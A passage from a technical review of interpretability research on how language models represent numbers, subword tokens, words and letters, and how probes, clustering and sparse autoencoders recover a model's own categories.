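To test whether the model uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation for a′ with the fitted helix for a. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer to a + b. They compared the helix with the real activation for a, the nine directions of greatest variation (PCA), the circles without the line, and a polynomial in a. The table gives each fit's effect at its best layer in GPT-J, as a percentage of the real activation's effect at its own best layer.

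| Task | Helix (%) | Circles only (%) | Polynomial (%) | PCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 37 | 74 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 39 | 83 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 83 | 96 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 62 | 85 |

For addition and subtraction, the waves account for most of the helix's effect, and the line adds a little. Waves suit these tasks because adding numbers corresponds to adding their angles. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the flexibility of a nine-part formula does not by itself explain the result. But the helix did worse than PCA on multiplication and division, and on division it did no better than the polynomial, which contains no waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks.

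These codes overlap more than their names suggest. The wave with period 10 is exactly the circle for the units digit. Periods 2 and 5 together contain the same information, because a number's parity and its remainder after division by 5 determine its last digit. For the tens digit, the angle of the wave with period 100 is

2πn/100 = 2πt/10 + 2πu/100,

plus whole turns. This is the tens digit's angle plus an extra 0° to 32.4° that depends on the units digit. A linear map can rotate the circle by half of that range, leaving an error of at most 16.2°. Since neighbouring digits are 36° apart, the nearest digit is still the right one. Without noise, a circular probe for the tens digit would therefore succeed on a smooth wave as well as on a separate digit code.

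Numbers that share a tens digit can distinguish the two codes. If the network stores separate digits, 370 and 379 should have the same tens angle. If it stores a smooth wave with period 100, their angles should differ by about 32°. The wave alone leaves a margin of error of only 1.8° for reading the tens digit, and the equivalent wave for the hundreds digit leaves 0.18°. The perfect score at Mistral's best layer therefore suggests that the network separates digits more sharply than one wave per digit would.

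With enough periods, however, a sum of waves can reproduce any pattern over 1,000 numbers, including a separate digit code, so the difference disappears. A claim that a network uses waves is therefore informative only if a few periods are enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark's result for addition meets this condition with four periods.

### A magnitude alongside the digits

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) supports the idea that a magnitude code exists alongside the periodic one. The researchers trained linear probes to predict log₂ of numbers written in ordinary and scientific notation. On artificial prompts, a single probe for Mistral-7B worked for both notations, with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3%. On numbers in scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%.

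Probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other, with an R² of 0.56 in one direction and 0.34 in the other. As with Martorell's grid formats, the two notations may still share a code, since a probe trained on both succeeded. But Yuchi and colleagues warn that the 2.3% figure depends on probes fitted to very specific prompts.

A magnitude this noisy can't support exact arithmetic, or even comparison of numbers that are close together. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their predicted magnitudes was no better than guessing. A linear probe trained directly on which number was larger did much better in four of the seven models, so these models must have information about the comparison that isn't in the two magnitude estimates. Yuchi and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so their study can't show whether the models use the magnitude code.

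*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues for a logarithmic code, in which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Such a code is close enough to linear over short ranges for linear probes to work. The study identifies Levy and Geva's digit circles as the main threat to this interpretation. The planned check for periodic patterns would run only if the linear, logarithmic and power-law models all fitted poorly, with an R² below 0.20. Every fit exceeded 0.68, so the check never took place. The threshold was too low to test the alternative, because a smooth curve can fit well even when the exact number is encoded in the residual. In the worked example, a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.63 on a purely circular code, although this R² and the study's measure different things.

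### Where modular codes come from

Number representations can contain a strong periodic pattern even when a linear probe can't read remainders from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly patterns with different periods appear in number embeddings. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in every model they examined, including older word embeddings, and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Yet linear probes on these counts, and on the embeddings of an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network), could not predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

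A one-dimensional example explains how this can happen. Place each number n at the position

A × (n mod 10) + B × ⌊n/10⌋,

where n mod 10 is the last digit and ⌊n/10⌋ is the number without it. If B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit form a cluster, and a linear probe can separate the ten clusters. If B is large, the numbers fall in their usual order, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 again and again. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals and is right at most 10.9% of the time for 1,000 numbers. The strength of the period-10 pattern depends only on A, so it is the same in both cases. In the LSTM, this pattern was stronger than in a transformer trained on the same text, but variation among numbers with the same last digit drowned it out.

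Results for published models include a clear frame mismatch. Fu and colleagues scored linear probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
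| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

For Llama 3 8B, the probe for remainders after division by 7 does no better than chance. But Kadlčík and colleagues could identify almost every number from Llama 3 embeddings, and the number determines the remainder, so the information is present. The remainder equals (2h + 3t + u) mod 7, where h, t and u are the hundreds, tens and units digits. Knowing one digit therefore barely helps predict the remainder when the other two vary freely, and a weighted sum of separate digit codes can't compute it. The remainder is readable in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. That model's good scores for division by 2, 5 and 10 also suggest that size alone doesn't explain why the sinusoidal probe failed on OLMo 2 32B.

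To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, changing one condition at a time. A transformer trained on the original text scored 85.4 for mod 10. When they replaced the text's numbers with sequences of numbers from other documents, breaking the link between numbers and the surrounding words, the score fell to 28.8. When they prevented numbers from interacting with one another during training, the score was 45.0. It fell to chance when they drew every number at random, keeping only the overall frequencies. The wave patterns remained in all these conditions.

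The scores also depended on the architecture and optimiser. Two newer kinds of recurrent network scored almost as well as the transformer. The LSTM stayed near chance until Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which raised its mod 10 score to 39. Changing the optimiser, the method that updates the weights, lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1.

In models trained only on addition, probe accuracy depended on how the tokenizer divided the numbers. When it split a nine-digit number into three tokens of three digits, each output token was a sum modulo 1000, apart from a carried 1. The model therefore had to solve a modular problem for every token, and the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When every number and sum fitted in one token, the model didn't have to solve a modular problem. The wave patterns then varied with the optimiser and random seed, and the probes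 stayed near chance.

The written base also determined which remainders probes could read. In models trained on six-digit addition, probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the numbers were in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 when they were in base 15. Probes found none in base 16. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, can't be written as a product of two smaller numbers that share no common factor, so the model can't split the task into independent parts.

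## Words, subword tokens and characters

How a tokenizer divides a number affects which of the number's properties a probe can read, and the same is true of words. Most language models receive text as subword tokens. The usual method for choosing these tokens, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words become one token and rarer words become several.

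Subword tokens often have no meaning of their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama-2-7B, whose tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, but "hawaii" into four.

The label "adjective" applies to the whole word "Northeastern", not to any of its four tokens. The network has four vectors for this word at each layer, but a part-of-speech probe takes only one, so the experimenter must choose one of the four or combine them, a step called pooling. Spelling labels raise the opposite problem because a single vector stands for several letters.

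### Which vector stands for the word

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested this choice in nine languages. They used two frozen multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and nonlinear probes with 50 hidden units. They compared nine ways of getting one vector for a word:

- the first subword's vector, the last one's, or the last two side by side
- a weighted mix of the first and last
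- the sum, the average, or the largest value of each coordinate
- a weighted average, with weights learned by a small network
- the output of an LSTM that reads the vectors in order.

The table gives some of their scores for mBERT at layer 6, in per cent.

| Label | First | Last | Average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
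| German noun gender | 60.5 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Arabic noun case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| English part of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| English entity type | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 |

Finnish marks case at the end of the noun. "Talo" means "house", "talossa" means "in the house" and "talosta" means "out of the house". In the lower layers, the probe on the last subword was about eight times as accurate as the one on the first. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the probe on the first subword was at most about 12% accurate in those layers, close to random guessing among the task's 12 cases.

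This failure comes from reading the wrong position, so adding a hidden layer to the probe does not help. In the embedding layer, each vector encodes only its own token and that token's position in the sentence. Both models let every token attend to the tokens before and after it, so higher layers can copy information about the ending into the first subword's vector, and the gap shrinks. A model that reads from left to right, such as Llama, can't do this, so only the last subword's vector can combine information from the whole word.

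Arabic case is the only exception among the 14 morphological labels. Ács and colleagues suggest that modern Arabic often drops the case ending, so the best clue may be the preceding word, which is closer to the first subword. But with only 200 test sentences, a three-point difference is about one standard error.

English is a poor language for testing how to represent a word from its subwords, because mBERT splits only 14% of English words, compared with 67% of Finnish words. Averaging the subwords scored 14 points lower than using the last subword on Czech adjectives, presumably because the stem's vectors vary in ways unrelated to gender. A small network trained to weight mBERT's subwords gave the last one the highest weight in 84% of words.

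The choice seems to matter less when researchers train the whole network. In *LAMB*, McCarthy (2026) fine-tuned 15 models to label parts of speech in Latin, using the first subword, the last, or learned weights. Across eight training configurations and six random seeds, he detected no overall effect of pooling on any of the three test sets. Fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, so the network, unlike a frozen one, can learn to move the necessary information to whichever token the classifier reads. Part of speech was also one of the labels least affected by pooling in the 2021 study, except in Korean.

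McCarthy also reports a 2025 study of Latin by Hudspeth and colleagues. For morphological features in texts unlike the training data, using the last subword gave a score of 80.2%, compared with 79.4% for the first subword and 77.6% for the average. For names, the last subword scored 38.4%, the first 35.5% and the average 37.0%, but averaging did best when the tokenizer took word structure into account. These gaps are much smaller than the 58 points for Finnish case, but they are large enough to change how two similar models rank. Someone probing a frozen network still needs to compare several kinds of pooling before concluding that a property is missing.

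### Tokens that become unreadable

If the last token's vector represents the whole word, it might store the earlier tokens as a list, or it might replace them with a code for the word. Feucht and colleagues tested the first possibility with linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each probe took the vector at one position and predicted the token at that position, at one, two or three positions before it, or at the position after it. They trained a separate probe for each of these five offsets at each of the 32 layers, as well as on the embeddings and the final output. The training data were 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text.

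They then tested the probes on factual prompts that the models completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama 2. Accuracy for the current token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject such as "Star Wars", but not at other kinds of token. When the subject was a single token, the probes could still identify the previous token almost every time. The same drop appeared at the ends of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles.

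The same probes worked at other positions in the same layers, so the steep drop was not simply due to weak probes. Feucht and colleagues also argue that it was not caused by the probes seeing too few names during training, because the first and middle tokens of names did not show the same drop. The token sequences in the test were also about equally rare in the training data whether or not they belonged to subjects, with a median of zero occurrences for both kinds.

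The effect that Feucht and colleagues call "erasure" may not be a loss of information, because a linear probe can fail even when the information is still present. If the vector identifies the word as "northeastern", it also determines that the last token was "astern". A linear probe could learn this connection from examples of the word, but most of the test words never appeared in its training data. The result therefore suggests that the network has stopped representing tokens in a form shared across words. This is a frame mismatch, because the probe's labels identify tokens while the network represents words.

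Alternatively, the network may still encode each token linearly at the end of a word, but along different directions from usual. A probe trained on all kinds of token could miss this code, because most of its training examples would fit the usual directions. Training a separate probe on the last tokens of words, and testing it on new words with familiar tokens, would help distinguish these explanations.

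Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for finding the units that a model treats as words. Let δ(t, i) be the probability that the probes give to the correct token at position t + i in layer 1, minus the probability they give it in layer 9. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ±δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n).

For every position t in the sequence, the sum covers the two tokens before t (i = −1 and i = −2). The sign is positive if the token at t + i is inside the sequence and negative if it is outside. A sequence therefore scores highly if its own tokens become hard to read while the tokens before it remain readable.

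In the 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found 1,808 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It missed more than 98% of the words and names in the text. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, it found 892 sequences, only 5% of them words or names. Some of the rest were longer expressions such as "gold medalists", and others were fragments such as "an unincorpor". The drop in token accuracy is clear on average, but it does not reliably identify individual words.

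### Whole words at the last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for representations of whole words. They first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. Their probe classified a new vector by the labels of its four nearest neighbours. With the last token's vector, the probe's accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13.

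The model might only have been recognising pairs of tokens that often occur together. To check, Kaplan and colleagues applied the probe to the second-to-last token of longer words, where it reached only 61%. This control is weaker than it looks, because a detector of common pairs would also do better on the last token. In a three-token word, the model has processed one pair by the second token and two by the third.

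Two further tests identified which word the vector represented, and neither needed a trained probe. In the first, the researchers split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". They then searched the model's input embeddings for the one closest to the last piece's vector. By layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. With misspelled words, the closest embedding was that of the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases. This test uses the model's own word vectors as labels, so the experimenter does not have to guess how the network encodes a word.

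Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt for repeating a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote out all the tokens of the original word in 64% of cases. Although the linear probes for individual tokens lose accuracy over roughly the same layers of this model, the tokens must often still be recoverable, at least by the network itself.

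For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the right answer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's internal vocabulary may lack these words. But the test requires a vector from the middle of the network to work as an input at the bottom, and a vector could fail at this even if later layers can use it in its normal place.

The whole-word vector seems to form in two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first, and then this attention falls by up to 90%. After that, the MLP layers add vectors that resemble the whole word. The researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the additions that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of last-token vectors that matched the word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of other additions had almost no effect.

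The test itself partly causes this fall, because the researchers removed exactly the additions that pointed towards the word. Their second test avoids the problem by measuring the model's answers. When country names were split into two tokens, Llama 2 named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing random additions reduced this to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model therefore seems to use the whole-word code to retrieve facts.

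Kaplan and colleagues gave multi-token words their own entries in Llama 2's vocabulary. They converted each word's last-token vector into new input and output embeddings, then adjusted these in a short training run without changing the rest of the model. On Arabic Wikipedia, the modified model predicted the next token correctly 53.2% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the original. Accuracy was 21.1% when the new embeddings came from averaging the word's token embeddings instead, so the average is a poor substitute for the vector that the network builds from those tokens.

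### Letters inside a token

A tokenizer turns "cats" into a single number, which doesn't indicate that the word contains an "a". A model can still learn something about spelling, because the same word is often split in different ways. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) point out in *What do tokens know about their characters* that GPT's tokenizer gives "dictionary" one token after a space but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one. Misspellings and related words produce more versions. A model that has learned which letters the tokens contain can connect all these versions.

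To measure this knowledge, they trained a nonlinear probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict, from a token's embedding alone, whether the token contained that letter. They balanced the examples and kept related words such as "dive" and "diving" together in either the training or the test data. On the embeddings of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the probes had an average F1 score of 93.7%, compared with 48.4% on random vectors.

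Grammar explains part of this. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe could predict "y" from signs that a token is an adverb. When Kaushal and Mahowald gave their probes only predicted parts of speech and entity types, the average F1 score was at most 61.2%, so most of the result for GPT-J must come from something else in the embeddings.

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, set a harder task. They trained a small language model as a probe to spell a whole token, letter by letter, from its embedding. They used 32,000 tokens for training and 1,000 others for testing. The probe spelled between 27% and 41% of the test tokens exactly right, depending on which model the embeddings came from. Accuracy fell to between 16% and 20% when they removed training tokens that were similar or related to the test tokens. The probe spelled no tokens correctly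 from random vectors.

These results are more convincing because the test tokens were not in the probes' training data. Memorised spellings would not help with them, so the probes must have used some regular connection between spelling and embedding.

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reached the more negative conclusion that embeddings don't fully encode a token's letters. The researchers studied LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B, using lower-case tokens of at least five letters. When prompted with a few examples, LLaMA3 spelled 94.4% of the tokens correctly and Amber 58.9%. The researchers then trained nonlinear probes to predict each of a token's first five letters from its embedding. For every model except Amber, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later letter. For Amber, accuracy was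 much lower even on the first letter. According to a footnote, which gives no scores, a linear classifier could not extract the letters from the embeddings.

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different labels and read the activations in different places.

| Study | Label | Where the probe read | Result on new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushal and Mahowald | Whether a letter occurs anywhere | Embedding | F1 of 93.7% for GPT-J |
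| Itzhak and Levy | All letters in order | Embedding | 16–20% exactly right without related tokens in training |
| Hiraoka and Inui | The letter in a given place | Embedding | Over 80% for the first letter in three models, falling for later ones |
| Hiraoka and Inui | The letter in a given place | Later layers, while the model spells | Almost perfect near the top |

A high score for single letters is compatible with a low score for whole spellings. If a probe is right about each of 26 letters 93.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 26 right for only 18% of tokens. Even 26 correct answers don't distinguish "dog" from "god", which contain the same letters. In GPT-J, the letter probes did almost as well when the letter was second in the token (94.5%) as when it was first (95.2%), and they stayed above chance beyond the tenth letter. Their labels didn't include the letter's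 position. The embeddings may therefore encode which letters a token contains without encoding where they are. The studies also used different models, so the difference in labels can't explain the whole difference in scores.

Counting letters from the start may also be the wrong frame. The tokens that the GPT-J probe most confidently classified as containing a "y" all ended in "ly". If an embedding encodes this ending, a linear probe for the fifth letter would have to combine it with the length of the stem, because the "y" is the fifth letter of "badly" but the seventh of "quietly". Similarly, a probe for black discs has to combine "mine" with the player to move. If this explanation is right, counting letters from the end should improve the probe's accuracy on later letters, and so should testing tokens that all have the same length. If neither helps, the embeddings probably lack the information.

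Hiraoka and Inui also probed the later layers, but at a different position. To predict the third letter of "token", they used the vector at the "o" in a prompt where the model had already written "t" and "o". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, fell in the middle in three of the four models, and then rose sharply. In LLaMA3, the rise came a little less than halfway up the network. In three of the four models, the rise came at the layer where attention to the original token was strongest, as we would expect if the model retrieves the next letter from that token.

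Near the top of the network, the vector at that position is used to predict the next letter, so a successful probe there mostly confirms that the model can spell. It does not show that the later layers add the spelling to the token's own vector. Probing the original token's position at each layer with the same labels would test this.

The linear classifier's failure also leaves a gap, because the two earlier studies used only nonlinear probes and so can't show whether the embeddings encode letters linearly. Training a linear probe on the embeddings that Hiraoka and Inui used, to predict whether a letter occurs anywhere in a token, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the probe. If it succeeded, the letters would be linearly readable, and the fixed-position labels would explain the earlier failure. If it failed while a nonlinear probe succeeded, the embeddings might encode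 letters nonlinearly, or encode larger units, such as endings, from which single letters can't be read linearly.

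## Learning a model's own categories with few or no labels

A probe for single letters can't reveal whether an embedding encodes word endings. Its outputs are limited to the categories in its training labels, so a good score shows that the activations contain enough information to reproduce those categories, but not which categories the network uses. Researchers have therefore tried withholding part or all of the labelling scheme to see which categories emerge.

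### Why supervised probes agree with their labels

A linear probe can learn any grouping of animal species if the network represents each species with its own direction. Ten species can be split into two groups in 511 ways, including "mammal or not" and a random split. A probe that identifies mammals perfectly therefore doesn't show that the network groups them together.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, make a similar criticism of probes for linguistic categories. A supervised probe can fit weak patterns in a large activation vector, so its output may match an annotation scheme that plays little part in how the network organises its input. They wanted a test in which the probe would have to form a category such as "person" on its own before its output could match the human label.

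### Latent subclass learning

Latent subclass learning gives the probe only a yes/no label, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, date and so on). The probe then has to divide the entities into kinds by itself.

For a phrase with vector x, the probe computes N scores, sᵢ = Wᵢx, one for each hidden class. Michael and colleagues used N = 32. The probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = Σ e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(sᵢ)).

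This is a softmax over 33 classes, in which "no" has a fixed score of 0 and the other 32 all count as "yes". In a smaller example with three hidden classes scoring 2, 0 and −1, the exponentials add up to 8.76, so the probability of "yes" is 8.76/9.76, or 0.90. The probe assigns the phrase to the first class, which supplies 84% of the 8.76. The yes/no label constrains only that sum, so any of the hidden classes could supply it.

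The probe could solve this task by putting every entity in the same class. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two terms to the loss:

L_be = log N − H(average of C(x))

L_ie = average of H(C(x))

Here C(x) is the probability distribution over the hidden classes for one phrase, H is entropy, and the averages run over a batch of examples. The first term is smallest when all the classes are equally common, and the second when each phrase clearly belongs to one class. Neither term worked alone. With only the first, the probe spread each entity over about 31 of the 32 classes, and with only the second it put all of them in one class. Giving both terms the same weight, as the main experiments did, maximises the mutual information between the phrase and its hidden class.

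After training, the researchers compared the hidden classes with human labels. For each entity, precision is the share of entities in its hidden class that have the same human label, and recall is the share of entities with its human label that are in the same hidden class. They averaged each measure over all entities and combined the averages into an F1 score. The table gives results for BERT-large, a 24-layer version of BERT, on entities and on syntactic dependencies, the relations between words such as subject and object. The effective number of classes is the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy as the hidden classes.

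| Probe | Entities: F1 | Entities: effective classes | Dependencies: F1 | Dependencies: effective classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one class | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Yes/no labels only | 0.41 | 2.9 | 0.18 | 3.5 |
| Yes/no labels and both entropy terms | 0.48 | 7.0 | 0.22 | 15.0 |
| Full human labels | 0.87 | 8.6 | 0.84 | 21.9 |

The scores of 0.48 and 0.22 are about twice the score from putting everything in a single class, so the hidden classes overlap with the human ones. A score below 1 does not necessarily indicate a mistake, because a network need not share the annotators' categories. Most of the agreement in the last row, though, depends on giving the probe those categories.

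The human labels still had some influence on the method, because Michael and colleagues used F1 scores against them to choose the weights of the entropy terms. The entropy terms also push the probe to make more divisions than the yes/no task needs, and accuracy on that task fell from 96% to 88% for entities. Some of the divisions may exist only because of these terms. To reduce the effect of chance in training, the researchers trained five probes for each task in the main experiments and kept the one that agreed best with the other four. The selected probes had an F1 of 0.50 for entities and 0.19 for dependencies.

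### The categories that emerged

Michael and colleagues applied the same method to ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs. The two models favoured different entity types.

| Human label | F1, BERT-large | F1, ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

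ELMo's classes separate people from everything else, while BERT's classes group people with nationalities and with places such as countries and cities. BERT's activations probably still distinguish people from places, since the fully supervised probe reached 0.87 overall, but the distinction is not prominent enough for a probe to pick up without labels for it. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT's tokenizer may contribute by splitting rare words such as names into pieces.

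The hidden classes in both models also divided numbers differently from the human scheme, which separates cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"). They grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger cardinals separate.

For semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, the hidden classes were finer than the human ones. BERT's probe used the equivalent of 18.7 classes, compared with 8.7 in the annotations. The human label ARG1 had a precision of 0.50 but a recall of only 0.09, so its examples were scattered over many classes. This makes sense because the meaning of ARG1 in the annotation scheme depends on the verb. A supervised probe would not reveal this difference, since it can combine the finer classes to recover the label.

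The F1 score can mislead when used alone. BERT's input embeddings, which contain no context, scored 0.26 on semantic roles, slightly more than the full model's 0.24. But by a second measure, which corrects for chance, the embeddings' classes contained almost no information about the human labels. When the probe learns a category that people recognise, this is good evidence that the category is prominent in the activations. But Michael and colleagues warn that their method can miss structure that is present, so the network may use a category even if the probe doesn't learn it.

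### Two grammars for the same sentences

Another way to reduce dependence on a single labelling scheme is to compare two. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) compared Universal Dependencies (UD) with a variant called SUD. Both represent each sentence as a tree that links words to their heads, but UD tends to use content words as heads, while SUD often uses function words. In "slept in the house", UD attaches "house" to "slept" and "in" to "house", while SUD attaches "in" to "slept" and "house" to "in". The SUD trees were converted from the UD trees, so only the labels differed, as in the Othello experiments that replaced colours with owners.

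Probes fitted UD better than SUD across models, layers and most languages. UD's advantage was overwhelming for Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. SUD fitted better for Basque, and neither fitted clearly better for Finnish, Korean and Turkish.

These results may depend on the height of the trees as well as on the models, since taller trees may be harder for a probe to learn. In the example, the longest chain below "slept" has two links in UD and three in SUD. SUD trees are much taller in languages with many function words, and probes favoured UD in those languages. In languages that express the same relations with word endings, the two schemes had similar tree heights and similar scores. The study recommends checking the results with methods other than probing. Even a clear preference would only show which of two schemes designed by linguists fits better, and the network might use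 neither.

### Clustering the activations

Clustering doesn't need a yes/no question either. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) applied agglomerative clustering to BERT's vectors for words in context. It starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges similar clusters until a chosen number remains, here 1,000 per layer. People then labelled the clusters by hand. Some clusters matched concepts missing from the predefined lists of linguistic categories, so no probe trained on those lists could have found them.

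A cluster that matches no human category is not necessarily one that BERT uses. The choice of 1,000 clusters was a compromise between clusters that were too large (more than 1,000 tokens) and too small (fewer than five different words), and a different choice would have produced different boundaries. Each occurrence of a word also belongs to only one cluster at any given level, even though it can be a noun, a plural and the name of an animal at the same time.

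Michael and colleagues note that clustering also tends to find the properties that vary most, such as the identity or sense of a word. In the navigation network that Muryy and colleagues studied, clusters would reveal the target and heading but could miss the agent's location. The yes/no question in latent subclass learning is one way to direct the search toward a less prominent property, but the experimenter then chooses that property.

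### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder allows many categories to apply at once. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ).

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the directions dᵢ and eᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ to minimise

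‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The second penalises feature activity, so that most features are off for any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty by keeping only the k most active features. Neither version uses labels. People name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

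The sparsity penalty favours categories that let the autoencoder use fewer features for each input. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one to represent the same square.

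The nine combined features incur a lower penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the activation for a blue square is their sum, which has a length of √2. Two separate features would each have a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature would reproduce the activation equally well with a strength of about 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

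The same preference could hide a network's frame. Suppose the two properties are "mine" and "odd move" in Othello. Black plays on odd moves, so a feature for the combination is a feature for a black disc. A large enough autoencoder could therefore contain features for disc colour even though the network stores whether each disc is "mine".

### Board games as a test

Researchers rarely know which features an autoencoder should find, but in board games they at least know the state of the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two networks with the same design: Othello-GPT and a network trained on records of human chess games.

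They scored the features in two ways. For coverage, they took each statement of the form "this piece is on this square", found the single feature that predicted it best, and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they listed the statements that each feature predicted with at least 95% precision. They then rebuilt the board from the statements listed for the active features and scored the result by F1. The table gives the best scores.

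| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores on random networks matter because autoencoders can produce plausible-looking features even from untrained networks, as a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues found with language models. The board scores clearly separate trained networks from random ones.

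Karvonen and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' lower scores relative to linear probes to information that the autoencoders fail to capture. The difference between coverage and reconstruction suggests a further explanation. A feature for a common arrangement of several pieces is a poor detector of any one of them, because it misses positions where that piece appears in a different arrangement. It lowers coverage but still helps to reconstruct the board. Low coverage can therefore also result from a frame mismatch between features for arrangements and labels for squares. The researchers acknowledge that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions", since people chose the list of board properties.

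The Othello coverage may also be too low because of how it is calculated. Cao and colleagues report that the scoring suite divides by 192 properties, but only 128 can score when empty squares are excluded, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If the 0.52 in the table was calculated this way, the corrected figure is 0.78.

On inspection, the interpretable features usually represented the board from the perspective of the player to move, for example "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". To avoid complications from this, Karvonen and colleagues used only activations from just before White's move. "Mine" always means White's there, so either set of labels would give the same scores, and the scores can't be used to choose between the frames.

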